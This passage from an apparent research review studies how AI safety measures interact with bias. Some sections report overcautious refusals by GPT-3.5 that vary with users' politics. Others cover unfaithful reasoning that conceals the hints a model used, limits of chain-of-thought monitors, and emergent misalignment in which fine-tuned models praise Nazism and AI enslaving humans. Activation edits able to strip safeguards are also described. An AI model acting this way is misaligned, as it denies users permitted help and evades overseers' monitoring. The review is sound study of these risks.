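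Hiding that higher threshold can be worse than publishing it. If applicants believe it is 1.9 when it is 2, those who adapt stop just short, and the lender refuses everyone with an original score between 0 and 2. That error of 0.1 makes the lender wrongly refuse nearly half of all applicants. If applicants instead overestimate the threshold by 0.1, the lender wrongly refuses only those who think it is just out of reach.

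Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from secrecy the price of opacity. They estimated it by simulating applicants' reactions, using 20,222 real loan records from the lending website Prosper. The extra error was about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other people's results, and about four points even when they had seen 4,096. The lender refused roughly half of the good applicants who had seen few results and would have been approved under a published rule. People with fewer connections therefore did worse for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay.

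The model assumes that adapting costs everyone the same, that the lender knows this cost, and that the lender doesn't anticipate applicants' mistaken beliefs. A lender that knew those beliefs could allow for them. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, so the price of opacity can be negative.

Secrecy doesn't always favour the same people either. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, studied people who infer a hidden rule from their peers and can improve their true quality in response. They found that even a rule chosen to maximise overall welfare can lower some groups' true quality, although in many cases every group can improve as much as possible. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, found that the disparity between groups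 can grow without limit if people take unreliable information at face value, but stays bounded if they weigh it against their prior beliefs. In the first case, the group that can adapt more easily may even lose more, presumably because it acts more on bad information.

Partial disclosure can work better than both full disclosure and secrecy. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of an employer who announces that an interview will test one of two skills but not which one. In one of their simulations, accuracy was 88.4% when people knew the exact rule and 99.2% when they knew only that it was one of three. The result assumes that people are cautious and adapt only if they would pass under every possible rule. People willing to take a risk might behave differently.

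*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a large field experiment in Kenya in which decision rules designed to withstand manipulation outperformed standard ones. The method is meant to work even when the rule is fully public.

These results apply only partly to a filter for weapons instructions. The lender counts every mistake equally and can make adapting to its rule not worthwhile for people who wouldn't repay. With a weapons filter, a determined attacker may put in far more effort than an ordinary user, and missing one dangerous message could do more harm than wrongly blocking thousands of harmless ones. These differences strengthen the case for keeping the filter's details secret, but not for withholding its false-positive rate for each group, since that rate is not the rule itself.

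### Applying a theorem to a deployed system

A theorem can prove that no system meets every standard, but it can't show how close a deployed system is to the best achievable trade-off. That depends on what else the developer could have built with the available data and money. A theorem also can't establish which standard should take priority. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

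Outsiders often can't tell from a system's results whether a trade-off is real or the result of bad design. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious decision-maker who detains everyone with a risk score above 30%. In both racial groups, 20% of people reoffend. The decision-maker uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. Only Black defendants are detained, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone.

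Someone who saw only the scores and outcomes could not detect this, because it depends on information that the decision-maker chose not to use. A developer who says that safety makes a disparity unavoidable may also have chosen not to use relevant information, and outsiders can check the claim only if they know what data the developer had and which alternatives it tried.

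## Experiments on how safety measures affect bias

To test whether a safety measure makes a system less fair, researchers can change the measure, keep the rest of the system the same, and compare bias before and after. Most of these experiments concern language models and race in the United States, and many used models that developers have since replaced.

### Toxicity filters and African American English

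Online platforms use toxicity classifiers to find offensive or abusive messages. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. It then compared their errors on tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them, and on tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

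The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. As in the hospital example, overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because crowdworkers had labelled most of those tweets offensive and it reproduced their labels.

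At least some of the labels were mistaken. Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. When the instructions didn't mention dialect, workers rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the drop suggests that others had misread ordinary speech as hostile.

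Other researchers have found much the same. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias with all five (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). Resende, Nery and colleagues still found bias against African American English in most of the tools they tested (*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, 2024).

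Biased labels can also make a filter less safe. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would block more harmless messages and miss more abuse, so better labels would improve both safety and fairness.

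There is also evidence that developers can reduce this bias with little loss of safety. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect hate speech while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on text in that dialect and barely affected the classifier's detection of hate speech. The effect on safety is hard to measure because the test labels can contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so a classifier that stops repeating a mistake can be marked wrong.

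### Language models trained to avoid toxic text

Developers also used toxicity labels to stop language models from writing offensive text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method trained the model further on non-toxic text, two steered it away from toxic words as it wrote, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

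They measured the side effects with perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing each next word from 20 equally likely ones. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

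Stronger detoxification widened the gap between how well GPT-2 predicted African American English and white-aligned English. Before detoxification, it was about three times worse at predicting African American English, and at the strongest setting of the other steering method it was almost 400 times worse. A model that performed this badly would be close to useless for speakers of the dialect, so the figure is better evidence that detoxification widens the gap than of how much it would widen it in a product.

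Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but its quality was consistently lower when the tweet was in African American English. The detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues again attribute the bias to the labels. Crowdworkers misjudge the dialect, and because many toxic comments attack minorities, words for those groups become false signals of toxicity. Strengthening such a method is like lowering the threshold of the biased filter in the earlier arithmetic, because in both cases part of the harm comes from a faulty classifier that the developer could improve.

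### Training on human preferences

Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between possible answers. The model usually learns first to imitate the answers people preferred, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers can do this second step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a separate model learns to predict people's choices and scores the language model's answers, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model learns from the pairs directly.

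Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested both versions on Llama-7B and on three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. All four are small by today's standards. They trained the models on about 100,000 examples from a public dataset that Anthropic built to make models helpful and harmless. They tested each model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after PPO or DPO.

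The researchers measured bias by asking the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. The models agreed with fewer than 40% of the statements before training and more than 80% afterwards, with most of the increase coming from supervised fine-tuning. Toxicity barely changed overall. It rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, probably because some of the preferred answers were themselves toxic, and fell again when the models learned from comparisons of preferred answers with rejected ones, which were more toxic on average.

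Training intended partly to make models harmless left them much more likely to endorse stereotypes. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. People tend to prefer helpful, agreeable answers, and a model that learns to agree may also agree with bigoted claims.

Their own results on a test of moral judgement give another reason to suspect this. The models read 983 descriptions of wrongful acts and had to say whether each was against human morality. The correct answer was always yes, and the share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to about 39%. A model that had simply become more likely to say yes to any question would do better on this test and worse on the stereotype test. Asking the models about the opposite of each stereotype would help to distinguish prejudice from a general tendency to agree.

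An agreeable model can still do harm by confirming a bigoted user's views. But if agreeableness is the cause of the bias, the remedy is to train the model to disagree when it should. That training could also make the model more truthful. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by an average of 25% after RLHF.

### Explicit and implicit bias

Asking a model whether it agrees with stereotypes measures explicit bias, and the ideal rate of agreement is 0%. These tests are limited because a model can learn to reject offensive statements without changing how it treats people.

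Tests of implicit bias measure associations without asking for an opinion. They are modelled on a psychological test that uses how quickly people sort words to infer their associations. For example, a language model might have to match the words "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with "revolver" about half the time, so the ideal score is 50%. A score of 50% therefore means something very different on a test of explicit bias.

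In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B with both explicit and implicit prompts. They compared the base model, which had only learned to predict text, with the aligned version, which Meta had further trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Their 9,232 prompts covered associations with unpleasant traits, guilt and weapons. They matched the two kinds of prompt closely in length and wording.

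| Llama 3 70B | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias against "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias against "black" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated explicit bias but made implicit bias much worse. A developer that tested only for explicit bias would have concluded that alignment had fixed the problem.

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal representation of "black" or "white" from an association test into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, the copied representation made "colour" the favoured answer almost exactly as much as one taken from a prompt that was plainly about colours. The base model represented both meanings about equally. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment discourages racist answers only when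 the model represents the subject as race.

One experiment tested whether making the aligned 8B model more aware of race would reduce its bias. Fine-tuning it on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the model's early layers worked just as well and also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. On questions about Black and white people from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, biased answers fell from 46.5% to 26.4%.

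Fine-tuning the early layers made the model somewhat less useful. It failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When Sun and colleagues changed all the layers, the rate rose to 16.8%, so part of the apparent improvement in that version may have come from evasive answers. They did not test whether the fine-tuned models still refused dangerous requests, so the experiment shows a way to reduce two kinds of bias together but not whether the models remained safe.

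A more basic objection is that the implicit test may not measure racial bias. If the aligned model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect only the colour's negative associations in English. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is reasonable for judging text that people will read, but less reasonable for predicting how a model would treat a job applicant.

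When the prompts used names associated with Black and white people, the aligned 70B model chose the Black name for the negative word only 38.5% of the time, which is a moderate bias against the white names by the test's standard. Greater awareness of race can lead a model to overcorrect, as when Google's Gemini image generator added racial diversity to pictures of historical figures.

The results on explicit bias also qualify the findings on preference training. Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave much like their small ones. But Meta's aligned 70B model rejected most stereotypes, while the aligned 8B model still agreed with 61.1%. The 70B model's size may have helped, and commercial developers also train on safety data that the public dataset lacked.

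### Prejudice about dialect

The way a person writes may give a model cues about their race, even when no one mentions it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied this in 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers.

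The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* uses 2,019 tweets with translations, along with unpaired tweets in African American English and standard English. One translated tweet, about waking from a bad dream, begins "I be so happy" in African American English and "I am so happy" in standard English. The researchers insert each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be…" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

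When GPT-4 was asked directly about African Americans, its top associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious". When it was given only text in African American English, the top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Tests with Appalachian English and misspelled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. Given only a tweet by a defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These numbers don't predict real sentencing, because courts don't decide cases from a single tweet. The models also associated speakers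 of African American English with less prestigious jobs, which is closer to real use because employers give language models applicants' own writing.

Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice, which supports CDT's argument that some bias grows with capability. However, the largest size class seems to have contained only one model, and the trend was measured in models older than those people use now.

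Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with such feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' overt associations with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The strength of their covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). With only nine prompts per model, the test could have missed a moderate change in either direction. OpenAI had also changed other parts of training between the two models.

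Hofmann and colleagues found no clear effect of human feedback on covert bias, while Sun and colleagues found a large increase in implicit bias after alignment. The two studies used different models and cues, and the results of Hofmann and colleagues' dialect test are harder to attribute to colour words. Together, the studies are good evidence that training a model to avoid racist statements can leave subtler bias in place, but weaker evidence that such training generally makes that bias worse.

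### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Safety training can also be unfair to users if a model refuses a request from one person and answers the same request from another. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5. Each conversation began with a short biography that suggested the user's politics, age, race, gender or favourite American football team. The user then made a sensitive request, either for a political argument or for information that OpenAI restricted. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or not, counting polite changes of subject as refusals.

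Political identity made the largest difference:

| Request | Refused for conservative users | Refused for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal argument | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was more willing to argue for a position that the user probably already held, so sycophancy also appears in a safety measure. People who want to understand the other side's arguments therefore get less help than people who want support for their own. When users asked for restricted information, such as how to cheat on a test, their political identity made no significant difference.

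The demographic results are less certain. GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often from women than from men, from Asian-American users than from other ethnic groups, and from younger users than from the oldest group. But ChatGPT wrote the biographies, and there were only five for each identity. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same race, refusals of these requests also differed significantly. Some of the apparent effects of race, age or gender may therefore come from details of the biographies. Different sets of biographies for the same race did give similar results for political requests.

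GPT-3.5 was even five percentage points more likely to refuse restricted information to fans of the Los Angeles Chargers than to fans of the Philadelphia Eagles. It tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters more like declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42), so the biographies probably affected refusals partly through assumptions about users' politics.

Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and answered for others. This selection makes disparities easier to find but exaggerates how common they would be in ordinary use. They also had no version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards, so they could not tell whether safety training created the disparities or exposed assumptions the model had already learned.

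Equal refusal rates are not always right. A developer might reasonably give a 13-year-old less information about a dangerous activity than an adult, but it has no comparable reason to refuse women more often than men. If a user could get an answer by pretending to be an older man, that would also be a way around the safeguard. Fixing the gender disparity could therefore improve both fairness and safety.

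### When harmful training produces both danger and bigotry

Researchers can also study the relationship between safety and bias by making a model less safe, as in experiments on emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The training examples had nothing to do with race, politics or violence.

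The fine-tuned model nevertheless gave dangerous advice, praised Nazi ideology and argued that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. One hypothesis is that many kinds of harmful behaviour depend on the same internal features, so training that strengthens one kind can strengthen the others. Other researchers have found a "toxic persona" feature that this sort of training strengthens, which supports the hypothesis.

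Betley and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that safety and bias problems can share a cause. But they mostly counted misaligned answers of all kinds together, so their main results don't show whether dangerous and bigoted answers increased by similar amounts.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then separately scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on topics outside the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left to get worse. For example, a rise from 20% to 40% uses up a quarter of the remaining 80 points, so it scores 0.25. The table shows the average change for each model.

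| Model | Dangerous content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.643 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.275 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.172 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.105 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.083 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Models that became more dangerous also became more discriminatory, and the eight models rank in almost the same order on both measures. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. Fine-tuning in general is therefore unlikely to have caused the misalignment in the other models.

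Safety and bias need separate tests even though the problems share a cause. In Gemma 3 12B, discrimination increased two and a half times as much as dangerous content. Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 on average across the models, yet none of their answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask counted as misaligned. Behaviour related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least, by no more than 0.176 in any model. A developer that retested a fine-tuned model only for the weapons risks in its safety framework could miss a large increase in discrimination.

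The results for the two newest models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Qwen3.8 27B barely changed, possibly because its unusual design prevented the fine-tuning method from modifying many of its components. Gemma 4 31B had small changes in danger and discrimination but a large increase in deception (0.425). Betley and colleagues had found stronger effects in OpenAI's more capable models, so it is too early to conclude that newer models are immune.

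Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset once and relied on other language models as judges. Fine-tuning also made some models less competent, which can look like bias on tests that compare answers with a correct one. Ministral, which had the largest changes, lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability.

### Unavoidable conflicts, poor design and missing tests

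| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Toxicity classifiers' errors on two dialects | False "offensive" labels: 46.3% against 9.0% | A badly designed measure, because of biased labels |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 before and after detoxification | Predictions worsened most for minority dialect and identity terms | A badly designed measure, for the same reason |
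| Li and colleagues, on preferences | Four small models before and after RLHF | Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% to over 80% | A change that the training data were not designed to prevent or detect |
| Sun and colleagues | Base and aligned Llama 3 | Explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose | A change that explicit tests miss, with a partial remedy |
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Overt bias fell, with no clear change in covert bias | An existing problem that usual tests miss |
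| Li and colleagues, on refusals | GPT-3.5's replies to different users | Refusals varied most with politics | An untested disparity of unknown origin |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight models before and after harmful training | Danger and discrimination usually rose together | A shared cause, with no conflict between safety and fairness |

None of these studies shows that a trade-off between safety and fairness is unavoidable, because none ruled out an alternative that would improve both. Xu and colleagues came closest to tracing a trade-off when they varied the strength of detoxification, but all four of their methods relied on the same flawed kind of data. The studies also do not prove that current developers can avoid every conflict. The successful remedies worked on a hate-speech classifier and an 8-billion-parameter model, and a company would need to check them against the dangers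 its own safeguards are meant to prevent.

Missing tests are a more common problem in the newer studies. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared stereotyping in language models across several kinds of bias and found more of it where researchers had published fewer benchmarks. When models completed sentences, stereotypes appeared in 69% of cases involving social class and 55% involving caste, but only 36% involving race. Developers may have reduced the biases they could easily measure. Alternatively, public concern about racism may have led researchers to write more tests and developers to train harder against it, in which case the tests themselves made less difference. Political stereotypes scored highest, despite having more benchmarks than some other kinds of bias, so writing a test is evidently not enough to fix the problem.

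## Experiments on whether transparency exposes bias and unsafe behaviour

A test finds only the biases that somebody thought to look for. If people could see how a model reached its answers, they might notice other biases, along with dangerous behaviour. The case for transparency as a means to safety and fairness depends on this, and researchers have tested it by showing observers a model's written reasoning, its internal workings or the inputs that most affected its answers, and measuring what they caught.

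### What a model's stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers want to monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if it includes whatever led to the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's stated reasoning may not reveal bias in its answers. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text to a prompt to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. Other researchers later tried the same thing on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length. Some of these models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, while using the hints to answer it.

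*Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often reasoning models acknowledge such hints. The rate was 69.7% according to one AI judge and 82.6% according to a method based partly on keyword matching. For hints that invited the model to flatter the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Any single figure for how honest a model's reasoning is therefore depends heavily on the method used to measure it, although both methods ranked the models in much the same order. Models from every family acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. If that holds outside the test, a monitor is more likely to catch a model breaking a rule than flattering someone.

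*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of testing, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about what "faithful" means, since any account of a decision leaves something out. But a monitor still needs to know about the hint, whether or not omitting it counts as unfaithful.

### Unstated reasons in hiring, lending and admissions

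Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that arise without artificial hints in seven models that screened job, loan and university applications. A language model read a small sample of applications and proposed features that might affect the decision. The researchers then generated pairs of applications that differed in only one feature, and checked whether the decisions differed and whether the reasoning cited that feature. They called a bias unstated if the reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decisions differed.

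All seven models had at least one unstated bias, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one and said good credit outweighed them in the other. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own.

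The unstated gender biases all favoured women, and the racial ones all favoured minorities. About a third of the estimated effects had confidence intervals that included zero, so some of the smaller effects may not be real. To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, and they detected it in 34 of 40 cases.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more than the other models. It mentioned one feature related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok often mentioned a person's background only to dismiss it, as in "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and Arcuschin and colleagues counted a dismissal as a mention. Their list of unstated biases would therefore omit an influence that Grok mentioned but wrongly denied. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, had as many unstated biases in the loan task as its ordinary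 counterpart.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found that a model's reasoning can fail to reveal bias in hiring decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to offer interviews to Black and female candidates. For the 63 CVs where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed the decision, its reasoning included no acknowledgement of either.

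They suggest that a chain of thought reveals more when a task is too hard to do without written steps. A model would probably have to work through a complicated cyberattack in writing, but it can easily reject a CV for one reason and write down another. Monitoring could therefore help against some dangerous behaviour but be nearly useless against bias. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

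Written reasoning might still make a model's decisions fairer, even if it explains them badly. The evidence is mixed:

- *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching reasoning on reduced implicit bias in some families of models, while leaving their other word associations intact.
- *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found it an unreliable remedy for gender bias. In two 32-billion-parameter models, it improved neither the test scores nor the way the models represented gender internally.
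- *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes 2025 work in which reasoning amplified social bias on the BBQ stereotype test.

A developer therefore can't assume that a model with visible reasoning is fairer than one without it.

### Finding race and gender inside a model

Karvonen and Marks also looked inside models. They began with a test that models usually pass. The CVs in each pair differ only in names and pronouns, and the prompt warns against discrimination. Four open models showed gaps of less than about two percentage points between Black and white candidates.

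The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, but kept the warnings. With details from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

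The bias also appeared when the CVs gave no names. Membership of an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, was enough to help a candidate. Removing names from applications would not have prevented this.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and gender. For race, they did the following:

1. They gave the model invented scenarios in which the person appeared to be either Black or white. At each layer they averaged the model's activations, the lists of numbers in which it represents a text, for each group.
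2. They subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction, *u*, along which the model's representation changes with race.
3. They measured how far each group's average lay along *u*, and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model read real CVs, they moved every activation, *v*, to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the two groups average 3 and −1, so the midpoint is 1. CVs at 2.5 and −0.5 would both move to 1, and the rest of each representation would stay the same. The researchers did this at every layer, and used a second direction for gender. A simpler method, which sets the value to zero instead of the midpoint, left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

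The remaining gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also worked on the CVs that signalled race only through a college, although the directions came from invented scenarios unrelated to colleges. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The first three losses are small, but the last might matter to an employer.

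This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that interpretability is not only for catastrophic risks. Researchers have used closely related methods to make models more honest and to stop them refusing requests, so a technique that can remove the influence of race on a decision can also remove a safeguard. Karvonen and Marks report side effects on the models' knowledge and on how many candidates they accepted, so a developer would still need to check that an edited model refuses dangerous requests.

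Their remedy seems to contradict that of Sun and colleagues, who reduced bias by making a model more aware of race. The tasks may explain the difference, since Sun and colleagues' model apparently missed that "black" referred to people, whereas the hiring models evidently recognised a candidate's race and used it. Either remedy might therefore fail on the other problem. Removing a characteristic would also be a mistake where it matters to the decision, as a patient's sex can in medicine.

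The study was also limited to Black and white candidates and to men and women, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. The repair method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use it on the open models but not on GPT-4o or Claude. They found the bias by comparing decisions on paired CVs, which anyone who can use a model can do, and not by looking inside the models.

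### Do visible workings help people catch errors?

Much of the case for transparency concerns people who use a model's advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps them spot its mistakes. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions predicted the same price as each other for nearly every apartment.

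Participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions. They were no better at following it when it was right, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better to copy its predictions than to adjust them.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings, including that figure, had the information needed to spot the mistake, yet they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

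Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. When they added a note in their last experiment pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. People who saw the workings also corrected the model better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model.

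The mistake was a small example of distributional shift, because the apartment was unlike those the model was built for. By analogy, a hospital might protect patients better by warning doctors that a scan is unusual than by showing them how the model weighs each feature. But the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors reading scans may behave differently.

### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

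*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) studied explanations that highlight the words behind a recommendation. The researchers asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. An AI system gave them wrong advice in six cases, and each error matched the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women.

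One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two different models, but both gave the same advice on all 14 biographies, so they were equally biased in this test.

Neither highlighting gendered words nor highlighting job-related words made people more accurate. All three groups, including the one shown no explanations, were right 57% to 59% of the time, about as often as the AI. But the explanations changed the gender gap in errors. Without them, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men. Highlighting gendered words halved that gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

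The gendered words made people suspicious of the model, whose fairness they rated at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the other model. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it. But they were no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice, and overruled more of both. The gap between men and women narrowed partly because people mistook more of the men for teachers. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether fairness means equal error rates or fewer people wrongly judged.

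The job-related highlights are more worrying because they made equally biased advice look fair. A company could exploit this by choosing explanations that emphasise respectable factors, but explanations could also hide bias unintentionally, for example when a model relies on a proxy (a feature associated with gender). *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people recognise bias based directly on gender but not bias that worked through a proxy. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less equal between men and women.

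People's existing beliefs also affect how they respond to explanations. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations showing how a particular feature affected the outcome were best at revealing a problem, but only to people who already thought it unfair to use that feature. General descriptions of the model increased confidence among people who already trusted machine learning.

An explanation might work better if it described the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with simulated AI advice, and with that advice plus a simulated chart of the AI's racial bias. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates and between men and women. These gaps shrank when participants had the advice and shrank further when they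 also had the chart. The researchers concluded that the charts had made decisions fairer.

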